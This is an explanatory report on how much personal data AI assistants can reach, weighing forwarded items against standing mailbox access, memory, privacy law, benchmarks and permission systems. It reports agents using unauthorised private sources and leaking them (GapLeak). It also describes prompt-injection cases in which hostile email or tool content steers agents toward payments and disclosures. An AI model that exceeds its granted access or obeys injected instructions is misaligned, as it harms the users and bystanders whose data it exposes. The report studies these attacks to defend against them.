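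An assistant's memory is harder to clean than a chat history because it contains new text based on the old. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, trace what can happen to one medical restriction that a scheduling assistant stores and uses to propose an appointment. The company that runs the assistant can see it look up the restriction, the booking service sees the chosen time, and a later session can recover the restriction from a summary. The assistant may also write the restriction into its own instructions or into a saved routine for future bookings. Deleting the original record leaves all of these in place.

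Spreading a fact across records also weakens mathematical privacy guarantees. Under differential privacy, changing one record can alter the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. If a fact appears in k records, the general limit for that fact rises to e^(kε). With ε = 0.5, the limit is about 1.6 for a fact in one record and about 20 for a fact in six. A system designed to protect the whole group of records can do better, but its designers have to know which records belong together.

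*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting, withdrawing or deleting it.

An operator who forwards items with memory off can delete the conversation and be fairly sure what data remains. With memory on, forwarding loses much of this advantage. With a synced index, the operator has to rely on the vendor to remove passages from thousands of items that nobody chose individually.

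### People who never signed up

The driver in the example never agreed to let an assistant read anything. The mail provider asked only the mailbox owner for consent, although most messages in a mailbox come from other people. Forwarding has the same problem, since few people ask the sender before pasting an email into a chat.

The designs differ in how complete a profile of the driver they can build. Suppose the driver sends the owner 300 emails a year. A pull assistant can search all of them and combine the driver's shifts, pay, address and treatment into a profile that no single message contains. If the owner forwards one message in ten, as in the earlier estimates, a push assistant that remembers everything would hold about 30 of them after a year, and one without memory would hold only those in the current conversation.

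This kind of search can be more sensitive when someone senior runs it. According to Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations*, Benioff uses Slackbot, an AI tool in Slack, to scan conversations at the company and learn about concerns and operational problems. Employers could already read messages on Slack, but an employee who complained to two colleagues in a channel was relying partly on senior staff not having time to read every channel. The tool removes that protection without changing anyone's permissions.

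### Data minimisation in law

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of processing it, a principle called data minimisation. The regulation doesn't apply to people who process data for purely personal or household reasons, but it does cover companies that supply the means of doing so. The owner in the example runs a business, so they have duties too.

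What counts as necessary depends on the purpose, which is usually clear from the request in a push design. Disputing the invoice requires six messages, and the easiest way for the owner to comply is to forward only those, without the quoted history. A push design can still break the rule if, for example, someone uploads a complete customer list to ask about one customer, which violates it as surely as connecting a database does.

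The rule is harder to apply to a pull design. With live search, the assistant read 31 messages to find six. The owner could defend this because the search turned up the forgotten delivery note. An always-on assistant that processes 50 messages a day to help with five needs a stronger justification, as does an index that copies all 40,000. Article 5 also requires purposes to be specified and explicit, which counts against a vendor that defines its purpose as helping with anything in the mailbox. That purpose would make every message relevant and leave the minimisation rule with almost nothing to exclude.

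The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a British version of the same rule, raised this concern in a January 2026 report on agentic AI. The new risks it listed include setting purposes too broadly to allow open-ended tasks, processing more personal information than the agent's instructions require, and concentrating personal information in personal assistants. The report discusses how the technology may develop and doesn't have the force of formal guidance, so it doesn't settle how much an always-on assistant may read.

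If a connector could open 40,000 messages but fetches only 31, a vendor can argue that it has processed only those 31. Article 25 of the GDPR weakens that argument, because it requires organisations to limit by default how accessible data is, as well as how much they collect, to what is necessary. How far this applies to unused permissions is open to interpretation, but it favours granting narrow access by default.

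The closest precedent for people like the driver comes from banking. An app with access to someone's bank account also gets the names of everyone they pay or receive money from. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, called these people silent parties in its 2020 guidelines on payment services. It accepted that a provider may have a legitimate interest in processing their data to deliver the service its customer asked for, but set strict limits on using the data for anything else. By analogy, an assistant could read the driver's email to help plan the shifts, but its vendor would have trouble justifying a lasting profile of the driver.

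The driver can also ask for erasure under Article 17. The owner can find and delete the email, and a forwarded copy if they remember the conversation. But if an assistant has turned the email into a summary, a preference about Tuesday shifts and a saved routine for planning them, somebody has to know that all three came from that email in order to erase them.

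## What the assistant can do under each design

Forwarding limits what an attacker or a careless assistant can expose, but it also limits what the assistant can do. How much the operator loses depends on whether they want the assistant to deal with an item they already have, find one they know exists, combine information from many items, or tell them about something they haven't seen.

### Four kinds of work

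Suppose a customer asks the owner of the disputed invoice to move a delivery from Tuesday to Thursday. The owner has the message open and wants a polite reply. Under a push design, the owner forwards the message with a note that Thursday is fine, and the assistant drafts the reply. Under a pull design, the owner asks the assistant to answer the customer's latest message, and it fetches the text and drafts much the same thing. Pull saves a few seconds and might also turn up the customer's request last month for morning deliveries, but an owner who deals with this customer every week probably remembers that.

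Finding the payment terms that the owner and the supplier agreed last year is harder. The owner knows the email exists but not when it arrived or what its subject line was. A pull assistant can search for "payment terms", then "30 days", then the name of the supplier's finance manager, while the owner does something else. With push, the assistant can suggest search words, but the owner has to run the searches and can read the answer as soon as they find the email.

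Combining many items can take longer still. To decide which supplier to drop, the owner wants to know how often each one delivered too little over the past year. The evidence is in 300 order confirmations, delivery notes and complaints. Forwarding them one at a time would take 100 minutes at 20 seconds each, plus the time spent finding them. An owner who keeps supplier mail in folders could export and upload a folder instead, so push can still work when the records are tidy.

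Some facts appear only as a pattern across items. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a personal computer, gives the example of a restaurant that someone orders from every Friday. A single receipt doesn't show that the order is a habit, and few people would forward a year of receipts to have an assistant order dinner.

Having access to everything doesn't guarantee a good answer to such questions. In *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 2,000 real files into the computers of three composite people and wrote 581 questions about them. The best system, ChatGPT's agent mode, correctly answered 62.8% of the questions about particular facts, but only 48.3% of those that required understanding the person, such as planning an afternoon around their habits and commitments. Results also varied with how orderly the files were. The same system correctly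 answered 90.3% of the factual questions for a legal executive and 31.2% for a student. When asked what the user usually did each week for their health, it found genuine health records but described the routine of the user's pet.

Agents also struggled on *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which has 133 questions about a much larger archive, 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. Agents running the leading models of March averaged 34.1%. Newer models should do better on both tests, but an owner who asks for a pattern across a year of messages still has reason to check some of the messages behind the answer.

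A push assistant can't help with an item the owner hasn't noticed, unless a rule forwards it. Suppose a software company writes that the owner's contract will renew on Friday at $1,200 a year instead of $600 unless they cancel. The message looks like a newsletter, so the owner never opens it. An always-on assistant can read it, check the contract and send a warning on Wednesday. A push assistant never receives it. The owner could have set a rule to forward anything containing the word "renewal", but only if they had already thought to watch for renewals.

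### Answers from half the record

A push design is also prone to errors caused by items the owner didn't forward. Suppose a supplier quoted $40 a box in January and charged $44 in June. The owner forwards the quotation and an invoice for 100 boxes, and asks whether the price is right. The assistant compares the two, reports an overcharge of $400 and drafts a firm complaint. But in March, in a thread about packaging, the owner had agreed to pay $44. Both forwarded documents are genuine and the arithmetic is correct, so nothing in the answer suggests a problem.

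The owner had forgotten the price rise, so they thought the invoice was wrong and left out the March message. Their choice of evidence passed the mistake on to the assistant, whose answer then seemed to confirm it. A search for the supplier's name would probably have found the message. Searches miss things too, but usually because of wording rather than the owner's beliefs.

A careful assistant might ask whether the two firms had agreed a later price. Some evidence suggests that models often miss such gaps. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) created the records of a fictional software company, including chat messages, meeting transcripts and documents, and wrote 699 questions that the records couldn't answer. GPT-4o recognised 88.7% of these as unanswerable when it had no documents, but only 25.3% when a search supplied related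 passages. Agents that ran their own searches, built on eight different models, recognised between 6.0% and 63.7%.

The comparison suggests that related but insufficient material can make a model more willing to answer, although declining is easy when a model has nothing to go on, and these models date from 2025 or earlier. The owner's two documents are also related but insufficient. Before sending the complaint, the owner could ask the assistant which missing documents would change its conclusion. A later price agreement is an obvious candidate.

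### Supplied documents and searched archives

No published experiment appears to have compared the two designs directly. A good one would give people the same tasks in their own mailboxes, have half of them forward items and half give the assistant standing access, and measure the quality of the answers and the time spent.

The nearest substitute is a benchmark in which a model answers the same questions twice, once with only the documents it needs and once with a full archive to search. Researchers call the first version an oracle condition. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) uses two oracle conditions, one limiting the search to the right company filing and the other to the right pages, and treats the results as upper bounds on what better searching could achieve.

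Three other studies give scores for both conditions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) used difficult research questions and a basic keyword search. Choubey and colleagues used their fictional company, which has 39,190 items, about as many as the owner's mailbox. Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Entities*, used 80 workplace questions, each needing several documents from a collection of 2,819. The scores are out of 100, but the studies mark answers differently, so the gaps are more comparable within a study than between studies.

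| Study | Model | Needed documents supplied | Model searches the archive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BrowseComp-Plus* | GPT-4.1 | 93.5 | 14.6 | 79 |
| Choubey and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8 | 25.4 | 60 |
| Choubey and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61.7 | 33.0 | 29 |
| Jeong and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 87.1 | 62.1 | 25 |
| Jeong and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22 |
| Jeong and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4 | 67.1 | 13 |

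Every model did better when it was given the documents. The 79-point gap mostly reflects an older model using a crude search tool, so the 2026 results are a better guide to current assistants. In that study, the agents that searched found only 56% to 67% of the documents they needed. Searching also took far more computation. GPT-5.5 processed about 206,500 tokens per question when it searched, compared with 7,100 when it was given the documents.

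Supplying the right documents doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026), most models scored between 67% and 91% when they had every fact they needed.

The gap can be small if the evidence is easy to find. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) checked the same claims against a small selected store of evidence and a full one. Overall accuracy was lower with the full store. But a method that searched only once did almost as well with the full store on FEVER, a set of claims about facts in Wikipedia. Of the 66 FEVER claims for which the store held evidence, it got 56 right with the full store and 57 with the selected one.

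Better organisation of the archive can also close the gap. Jeong and colleagues used software to create a page for each person, project or product that appeared in more than one document, linking to every document that mentioned it. With these pages, GPT-5.6 Sol got 80.8% of the answers right by searching, about the same as when it was given the documents. GPT-5.5 improved to 73.8%, still 13 points below its score when given the documents. The researchers acknowledge that the pages may bring together private information that was previously scattered, as a page about the owner's driver would.

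These comparisons flatter push because the supplied condition assumes perfect curation. Researchers know which documents contain the answer, whereas an operator has to remember them or search for them. If the operator includes each of k needed messages with independent probability p, the chance of including them all is p^k. An owner with a 90% chance of including each of the six messages in the invoice dispute would forward the full set only 53% of the time:

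0.9^6 ≈ 0.53

The benchmark scores give a rough idea of how careful the owner would need to be. Suppose GPT-5.5 scores 87.1% when the owner forwards every message it needs, and always answers wrongly when any are missing. Forwarding then matches the 62.1% the model scores by searching for itself if the selection is complete 62.1/87.1 ≈ 71% of the time. For a question that needs six messages, the owner would have to include each one with probability p ≈ 0.945. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which loses less by searching, the requirement rises to p ≈ 0.97.

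Both thresholds are too strict, because a model can sometimes answer correctly without every document. But an owner who forgets one message in ten could well get worse answers by forwarding than by letting the assistant search. The supplied-documents scores show what forwarding can achieve when the owner knows exactly what to send, which is most likely when they are already looking at the item.

### Irrelevant material in the context

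Curated input might also help by keeping distractions out of the context window. Choubey and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash under four conditions, which let them separate this effect from the difficulty of searching.

| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the needed evidence | 85.8 |
| All the material about the product in question, roughly 16 times as much text | 76.6 |
| A search tool for that product's material | 41.9 |
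| A search tool for the whole archive | 25.4 |

The extra text lowered the model's score by 9 points. Making the model search that text instead of reading it all lowered the score by another 35, and widening the search to the whole archive lowered it by 16 more. With this model, an owner who uploaded the supplier's entire folder would have kept most of the benefit of choosing each message carefully. GPT-4o's score fell more with the extra text, by 23 points, but was slightly higher when it searched the product's material (43.4) than when it read all of it (38.8).

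Other studies of small or older models also find that extra text worsens performance. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context. All did worse with the longer context, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most also became more likely to invent answers about things that weren't in the documents.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied how a distraction works inside five open-weight models with at most about 8 billion parameters. They asked for the capital of Germany and measured the logit for "Berlin", the raw score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. Adding an unrelated sentence about computers before the question lowered the score by 1.1, and a longer version lowered it by 2.3. If the other words' scores stay the same, a drop of 2.3 cuts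 the odds of "Berlin" about tenfold. The false statement that the capital is Munich lowered the score by 2.6.

A small group of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, caused part of the drop in accuracy. These heads shifted some of their attention to the unrelated sentence, made its words more likely to appear in the output and contributed less to the right answer. Stopping about ten of them from reading that sentence recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks.

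Material that looks relevant but is wrong may matter more than the amount of material. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) filled 128,000-token contexts with different proportions of related but misleading passages. In three open-weight models, the first 10% of such passages sharply reduced accuracy, and adding more made little further difference. If the same holds for email, a search that returns a few out-of-date quotations could cause most of the loss of accuracy that a mailbox full of them would. Forwarding an old quotation by mistake could have the same effect.

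Newer models seem much less sensitive to how much text they are given. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning over networks of facts in contexts of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% throughout. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the change was not statistically significant, so a moderate decline is possible but not established. The type of filler also made little difference, but the filler included essays, computer code and Wikipedia text, which are probably easier to ignore than an old quotation from the same supplier.

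A stable average can still hide changes in individual answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. For each question i, they calculated Δᵢ, the model's accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. They then averaged these changes over all N questions in two ways:

average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

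instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Gains on some questions offset losses on others in the average change, but not in the instability measure. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, while its instability reached 4.9 points after a correction for random variation. On the tenth of questions where accuracy dropped most, it fell by up to 12.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 53.2 points for Mistral-Large-3. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and allowing more reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Irrelevant text hurt different models on different questions, so an operator can't tell in advance which requests it will affect.

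Unrelated text seems to reduce the leading models' accuracy only slightly on average. Curating documents improves answers mainly by making sure the right ones are present, and an operator who forgets one loses that benefit.

### What continuous access adds

An always-on assistant can also work between requests. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, May 2026) describes ProAct, a system built to test how useful this is. ProAct uses the conversation and its memory to predict what a user will need next. It scores each prediction for relevance, timeliness, gaps in its information and how much new information it would gain, then researches those that score highly enough. For example, if somebody schedules a project review, it might prepare a summary of the project's risks before they ask for one.

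The researchers simulated conversations in 200 scenarios and compared ProAct with two alternatives. One did nothing between requests, and the other searched during idle time without first predicting what the user would need.

| Measure | No idle work | Idle search without predictions | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns needed to cover everything essential | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Turns in which the user had to ask for something | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
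| Claims without support in the facts | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens per scenario | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

ProAct saved the user about one request in nine. Searching during idle time without predictions saved only about 1%, so the benefit came mostly from predicting well what the user would want. ProAct anticipated about 43% of the needs the researchers marked as predictable. In a smaller test, a larger search budget raised that share, but the number of requests levelled off while the amount of computation kept rising.

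This gain did not depend on standing access to a mailbox. ProAct worked from the conversation, its memory and a sheet of fictional facts that the researchers supplied. A push assistant with a memory could do similar work on forwarded items, such as preparing for the supplier's likely reply in the invoice dispute, but it still couldn't warn the owner about the contract renewal. The scenarios were also designed to contain predictable needs, and Hu and colleagues caution that results from a synthetic benchmark don't guarantee the same benefit in real use.

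There seem to be no comparable measurements from real mailboxes, so the evidence that assistants notice things in everyday use is mostly personal accounts. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff reviews Meta's assistant favourably. Ulanoff somewhat nervously let Muse look through an inbox, where it found an important message Ulanoff had missed. Muse drafted a reply, the two edited it together, and Muse sent it. Ulanoff considers this proactivity the product's defining feature and concludes that personal agents will probably change the world.

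In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes using Muse, dots and Anthropic's Duet for a few months. Each morning, all three assistants report what is important in Siegler's inbox. Siegler also had Muse build a constantly updated checklist of messages that need a reply, with any deadlines. Without being asked, Muse added the status of replies Siegler was waiting for. At first, Siegler also checked the inbox, but now largely trusts the assistants to separate important mail from noise.

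Siegler rejects all the replies that AI assistants draft, wanting to know exactly what goes out under the name Siegler and finding the drafts tedious to review. The help Siegler values most therefore requires permission to read the whole inbox but not to send anything.

Both writers cover technology for a living and chose to try these products, so they aren't typical users. Judging an assistant by what it finds, such as the message Muse found for Ulanoff, also leaves out what it misses. Someone who has stopped reading their inbox won't see the messages an assistant overlooks, at least until a sender complains. An owner could test an assistant by spending a week reading every message after it reports and counting the ones it missed.

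### The operator's time

The most visible cost of push is the time spent forwarding. If the owner forwards five items a day and each takes 20 seconds, including a line of instructions, the yearly total is:

5 × 20 × 365 = 36,500 seconds ≈ 10 hours

An owner who forwards five items a day, at 20 seconds each, spends about 7 hours on it over 250 working days. The 20 seconds assumes that the message is already on the screen. If the owner forwards items every day of the year and also spends three minutes a day searching for one of the five, the total is about 28 hours.

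The owner also has to look through all 50 daily messages to choose the five to forward. At five seconds each, that takes about 25 hours a year. People without an assistant already spend this time, so forwarding doesn't add it, but an always-on assistant might reduce it. Reading a two-minute summary every morning takes about 12 hours a year, so doing that instead of looking through the inbox would save about 13 hours. An owner who reads the summary and still checks the inbox, as Siegler did at first, spends about 12 more hours a year.

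These figures leave out items the owner never forwards. Some aren't worth forwarding, such as a task that takes 20 seconds to forward and would save only 15. The owner overlooks others, and missing just one can cost as much as a year of forwarding. At $60 an hour, 10 hours of forwarding costs the owner about $600 a year, and missing one renewal notice can lead to an extra charge of the same size.

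## Narrowing access to a task, an item or a period

An owner can give the assistant access to only part of their data, such as a folder, one month of a calendar, or whatever software selects as necessary for a task. This option falls between forwarding single messages and connecting a whole mailbox, and it requires some mechanism to stop the assistant from reading the rest.

Telling the assistant to stay within its limits doesn't reliably keep it there. *GapLeak* (2026) studied web agents that lacked information they needed for a task. The agents turned to private sources they weren't authorised to use, then disclosed what they had collected when a website gave them manipulated guidance. Instructions to follow least privilege only partly reduced the disclosures, and the agents completed fewer tasks.

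Limits work better when the service enforces them. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) gave five small open-weight models tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and put hostile instructions in the content they fetched. After reading that content, each model chose its next action. Hagverdiyev submitted the same request for that action under a broad permission and under three narrow ones, which covered only the actions and items the task needed, so any difference in the outcome came from the permission.

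Between 8.9% and 37.8% of each model's decisions led to a harmful action under the broad permission, and none did under the narrow ones. The models were still easy to mislead. They chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks, and the broad permission allowed 1,649 of them. The narrow permissions also blocked nothing the tasks required, but Hagverdiyev wrote them by hand for each of the 128 scenarios. An owner would have to write their own or trust software to do it.

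The evidence on whether models still finish their tasks is weaker. In 24 attacked runs on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, attacks succeeded 11 times with broad permissions and never with narrow ones. The models completed 5 tasks with broad permissions and 6 with narrow ones, so narrowing did no visible harm, but models this weak would have failed most of the tasks anyway.

A narrow permission can't prevent harm that the assistant can do within it. If the assistant may read the six messages about the disputed invoice and reply to the supplier, hidden text in one of the messages could still make it agree to pay in full.

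### Addresses, rules and folders

The simplest boundary is to give the assistant its own email address that accepts mail only from the owner. The owner decides what to send there, and the assistant has no access to the owner's mailbox.

An owner who gets tired of forwarding may write a rule to do it. Suppose the rule forwards every message containing the word "invoice", which matches 5 of the 50 that arrive each day. With the earlier assumptions (1 message in 5,000 is hostile and the model obeys 1% of those it reads), and if hostile messages match the rule only as often as other mail does, the result is

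5 × 365 × 1/5,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0037 hijacks a year

But "invoice" is easy to guess, and a stranger can put it in a subject line. If every attacker does so, the rule forwards all the hostile messages among the day's 50, and the rate rises to 0.037 a year, the same as for an assistant connected to the whole mailbox. A hijack would still expose less, because the assistant can reach only what the rule has forwarded.

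A rule that matches the supplier's address is harder to exploit, but it would still forward messages from an attacker who had taken over the supplier's account. It would also keep running after the dispute was settled. A safer rule would collect likely messages in a folder, so the owner wouldn't have to search for them but would still choose which ones to forward.

Alternatively, the owner could label certain messages and let the assistant read only those. The owner could later withdraw a message by removing its label, but can't withdraw a forwarded copy. However, Gmail has no permission scope limited to a single label, so the connector's software would have to enforce the limit while holding a token for the whole mailbox. A bug in that software, or theft of the token, would expose the whole mailbox. Copying the chosen messages to a second mailbox and connecting only that one avoids this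 problem, because the mail provider enforces the boundary. Either method is a push design if the owner labels or copies the messages by hand, but has the same weakness as a forwarding rule if a filter does it automatically.

### Asking for the missing item

A push assistant can also ask for missing information. In the invoice dispute, the owner might forward five messages and forget the delivery company's note. The assistant sees that the supplier claims to have sent the full order and asks whether the delivery company wrote anything about it. The owner searches for the company's name, finds the note and forwards it.

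This ask-and-hand-over loop makes up for some of the owner's forgetfulness. An owner who remembers each of six messages with a probability of 90% sends the full set 53% of the time. If the assistant notices half of the omissions and the owner can then find the item, the chance for each message rises to 95%, and the chance of a full set to

0.95^6 ≈ 74%

That is slightly above 71%, the level at which forwarding gives answers as good as GPT-5.5 gets by searching for itself, according to the earlier estimate. It is a guess that the assistant notices half of the gaps, and models often answer without noticing that evidence is missing. The loop also stops whenever the owner is away.

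For each request, the owner decides what the assistant can see, and the assistant has no access to anything else. A hijacked assistant can still ask for more. It might say it needs last month's bank statement to check the payment, and the owner would have to realise that a bank statement has nothing to do with missing boxes.

### Permissions attached to parts of the data

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, built a version of this loop in which the user grants access to part of a source instead of handing over copies. The developer of each service arranges its data as a tree. A calendar, for instance, divides into years, months and days. A permission pairs one part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When an agent wants to see that month, the system works as follows:

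1. The agent calls the calendar, and AC4A intercepts the call.
2. A function supplied by the calendar's developer works out which permissions the call needs.
3. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has already granted. If nothing is left over, the call goes ahead.
4. If something is left over, AC4A blocks the call and reports what is missing. In the system's "Ask" mode, the agent then requests it from the user, who can add the permission in a dashboard.

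In the demonstration, the agent with permission to read the June calendar couldn't read July's or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the credit card details. AC4A enforces the same permissions on web pages by covering the forbidden parts before the agent sees the page.

A similar tree for mail, divided by sender or month, would provide the limits that Gmail's scopes lack. But Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a calendar, a travel site, a payment wallet and a game, and they report no rates for attacks or completed tasks. Somebody also has to map each service's functions to its data. The researchers did this for Outlook's calendar page without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break the mapping. The agent can still see any part of a page that nobody has mapped.

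Permissions in AC4A last until the user removes them, so an agent that got access to June's calendar for one meeting can still read it in December. *CreepScope* (2026) states that "pointwise authorization and lifecycle least privilege are different properties," meaning that a system can check every call correctly and still leave permissions in place after the task that justified them has ended. Single-use permissions would help, but Sharma and Grossman point out that someone would have to decide when each one expires.

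AC4A can also use a language model to fill in missing permissions. In one mode, the model proposes permissions and the user approves them. In another, called YOLO, the system grants whatever the agent turns out to need. The researchers say this mode provides no security beyond keeping a log. It shows how easily a fine-grained permission system can end up granting broad access once users no longer want to answer permission requests.

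### Working out the smallest grant

AC4A users must know which permissions a task needs, or have a model guess. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates those permissions instead. It sits between the agent and services such as Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and keeps the user's credentials from the agent. It starts with no permissions. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes authorise each step, ranks scopes that allow more operations as broader, and solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest set that covers the plan. It asks the user to approve any scope not yet granted, then checks every call against the approved set.

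For comparison, the researchers had language models choose the scopes. Proprietary models found the optimal set 70–83% of the time, and open-source models 20–34%. These scores are well below the 99.0% that Xu measured, probably in part because Xu's models were newer and picked from a list of grants that would all work. MiniScope added between 1% and 7% to the agent's running time. It also identified six connectors in real use that had more permissions than they needed. However, the test requests were synthetic. Xu also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique. If several sets qualify, the software uses its cost formula to choose between them.

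MiniScope's bigger limitation for a mailbox is that it can't grant anything narrower than an existing scope. The agent has to search for the delivery company's note, and the smallest Gmail scope that allows searching opens all 40,000 messages. Zhu and colleagues say the system doesn't stop an attacker who tricks the model into making extra calls within an approved scope. ShadowLeak needed only permission to read mail and open web pages, and a user would have approved both for the research task.

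*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that limits an agent's permission to individual actions, including their details. PAuth treats the user's request as the permission, such as a request to pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the request, and the agent passes it to both banks. At each bank, a language model translates it into a short program. This model sees only the request and a list of available tools, so hostile web pages or emails can't reach it.
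2. Ordinary software derives from that program the exact call the bank should expect. Chase expects a payment to the Citi card of one quarter of the balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record that also states where the figure came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the record. Chase verifies the signature, does the calculation and makes the payment. If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase checks with the user first.

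No permission remains afterwards. An OAuth permission to make transfers would have allowed any amount to any recipient, and even with a $500 limit, the agent could have paid $499 when the user meant $300.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. Instead of letting these calls through, PAuth would have asked the user about each one. All 100 tasks ran without a question when the researchers had rewritten the requests to spell out every detail, and 71 did with the original wording. The other 29 requests left something unspecified, such as which channels were "the necessary channels" to add a colleague to. Every service involved has to translate the request, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average per translation, depending on the model.

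PAuth suits payments better than searches. If the owner asks the assistant to refund $10 to the customer who sent it by mistake, the bank can identify the recipient from its own records. But if the owner asks whether an invoice is right, the assistant has to work out what to search for as it reads, so the mail provider would have to ask about each search or accept a vaguer rule. PAuth also assumes that users read each request carefully before signing it. It shows the request to every service involved, so a bank could learn why someone is making a payment, which it wouldn't under OAuth.

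### Filters that release part of the data

Another approach is a filter, a component that sees everything but passes on only what the task needs. An early example is AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues described in 2024. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a "data minimizer" model filters the user's stored information, and a second model that receives only the result deals with third parties. In the original test, an outside party tried to persuade the agent that the situation justified revealing more. The share of private data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent fell from 94% to 45% after a single such message. AirGapAgent protected 97%, because the model that read the message didn't have the data.

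*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which adds more layers of protection. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never communicates with outside services. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent that starts with no personal information and has to get what it needs through the filter. A firewall with fixed rules checks everything that passes between the temporary agent and the outside world, and another filter checks the agent's results before they return to the permanent agent. The system then deletes the temporary agent.

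In the researchers' example, a user wants a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool tells the agent to authorise a $500 payment to an attacker. The temporary agent may accept the message as genuine, but it can't use payment details it never received or carry the instruction into the next task. If the filter can't determine whether the temporary agent needs a piece of data, it can prompt the user to justify releasing it. The researchers report that AgentSandbox stayed useful and substantially reduced privacy risks, with and without attacks.

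*Minim* (June 2026) moves the filter to the user's side. It trims what the agent observes before sending it to a model that runs elsewhere. This limits what the model's provider receives, which the other systems in this section aren't designed to do.

*GapLeak* objects that filters like AirGapAgent's limit what an agent may use but not what it can reach. This criticism is fair if the model dealing with outsiders has another way to the original data, such as a connector or a shared folder. It applies less to AgentSandbox, where the temporary agent can get personal data only through the filter.

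AirGapAgent's filter reads information about the user, such as a phone number or a dietary requirement, which an attacker has few ways to tamper with. A mail filter, however, has to read messages from strangers to choose among them, so hostile text can reach the one component with access to everything. The filter then needs its own protection, such as having no way to act on what it reads. It can also make ordinary mistakes. If the owner asks about missing boxes and the filter drops the delivery company's note as irrelevant, nothing in the second model's input will show that the note exists.

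### Approval fatigue

Most of these systems prompt the user in uncertain cases, and people get tired of answering. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope would have prompted for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. An owner who makes five requests a day would get between 330 and 1,100 prompts a year. If an always-on assistant read 50 messages a day and needed confirmation for each, its owner would get 18,250 prompts a year.

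*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 16 people recruited for a study, only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away. The group was small and already used AI agents. When given a standard prompt during the study, they chose "Always Allow" in only 13.3% of their decisions, though people may behave differently when researchers are watching.

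If 99 of 100 requests are reasonable, a careful user will approve 99 of them, so frequent approval isn't necessarily careless. The danger is that the user will also approve the unreasonable one out of habit.

One remedy is to have software rule on the assistant's proposed actions, as Meta's Sentinel does for Muse. Muse's option to limit a permission to one task or period depends partly on Meta, because Gmail has no scope that ends with a task and Meta's software would have to enforce the limit. Meta could discard the token when the task or period ended, but until then the token would give access to the whole mailbox.

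Li and colleagues instead try to ask fewer questions and make each one more specific. Their system, Conleash, sits between an agent and its tools. Suppose a sales assistant tries to search a folder for prices. An ordinary prompt offers to allow the search tool once or always, and "always" covers every folder on the computer. Conleash describes the call by what it reads, where the data will go, how sensitive the data is, and what the call changes. It then offers choices such as allowing searches only in the current file or anywhere in the sales folder. If the user picks the sales folder, later searches there go ahead without a question, but a search of the home directory triggers a new question.

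Users can also set absolute rules in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to anyone external. Conleash converts these rules into a form that software can check. It tracks sensitive data through later steps, so it can block an email even if the agent compressed the file first.

On 984 test sequences, Conleash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking the user and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had agreed to. Li and colleagues report that it takes 8.2 milliseconds per step, but that excludes the 4.69 seconds a language model takes to classify each call. They hope to avoid most of that delay by preparing and storing classifications in advance.

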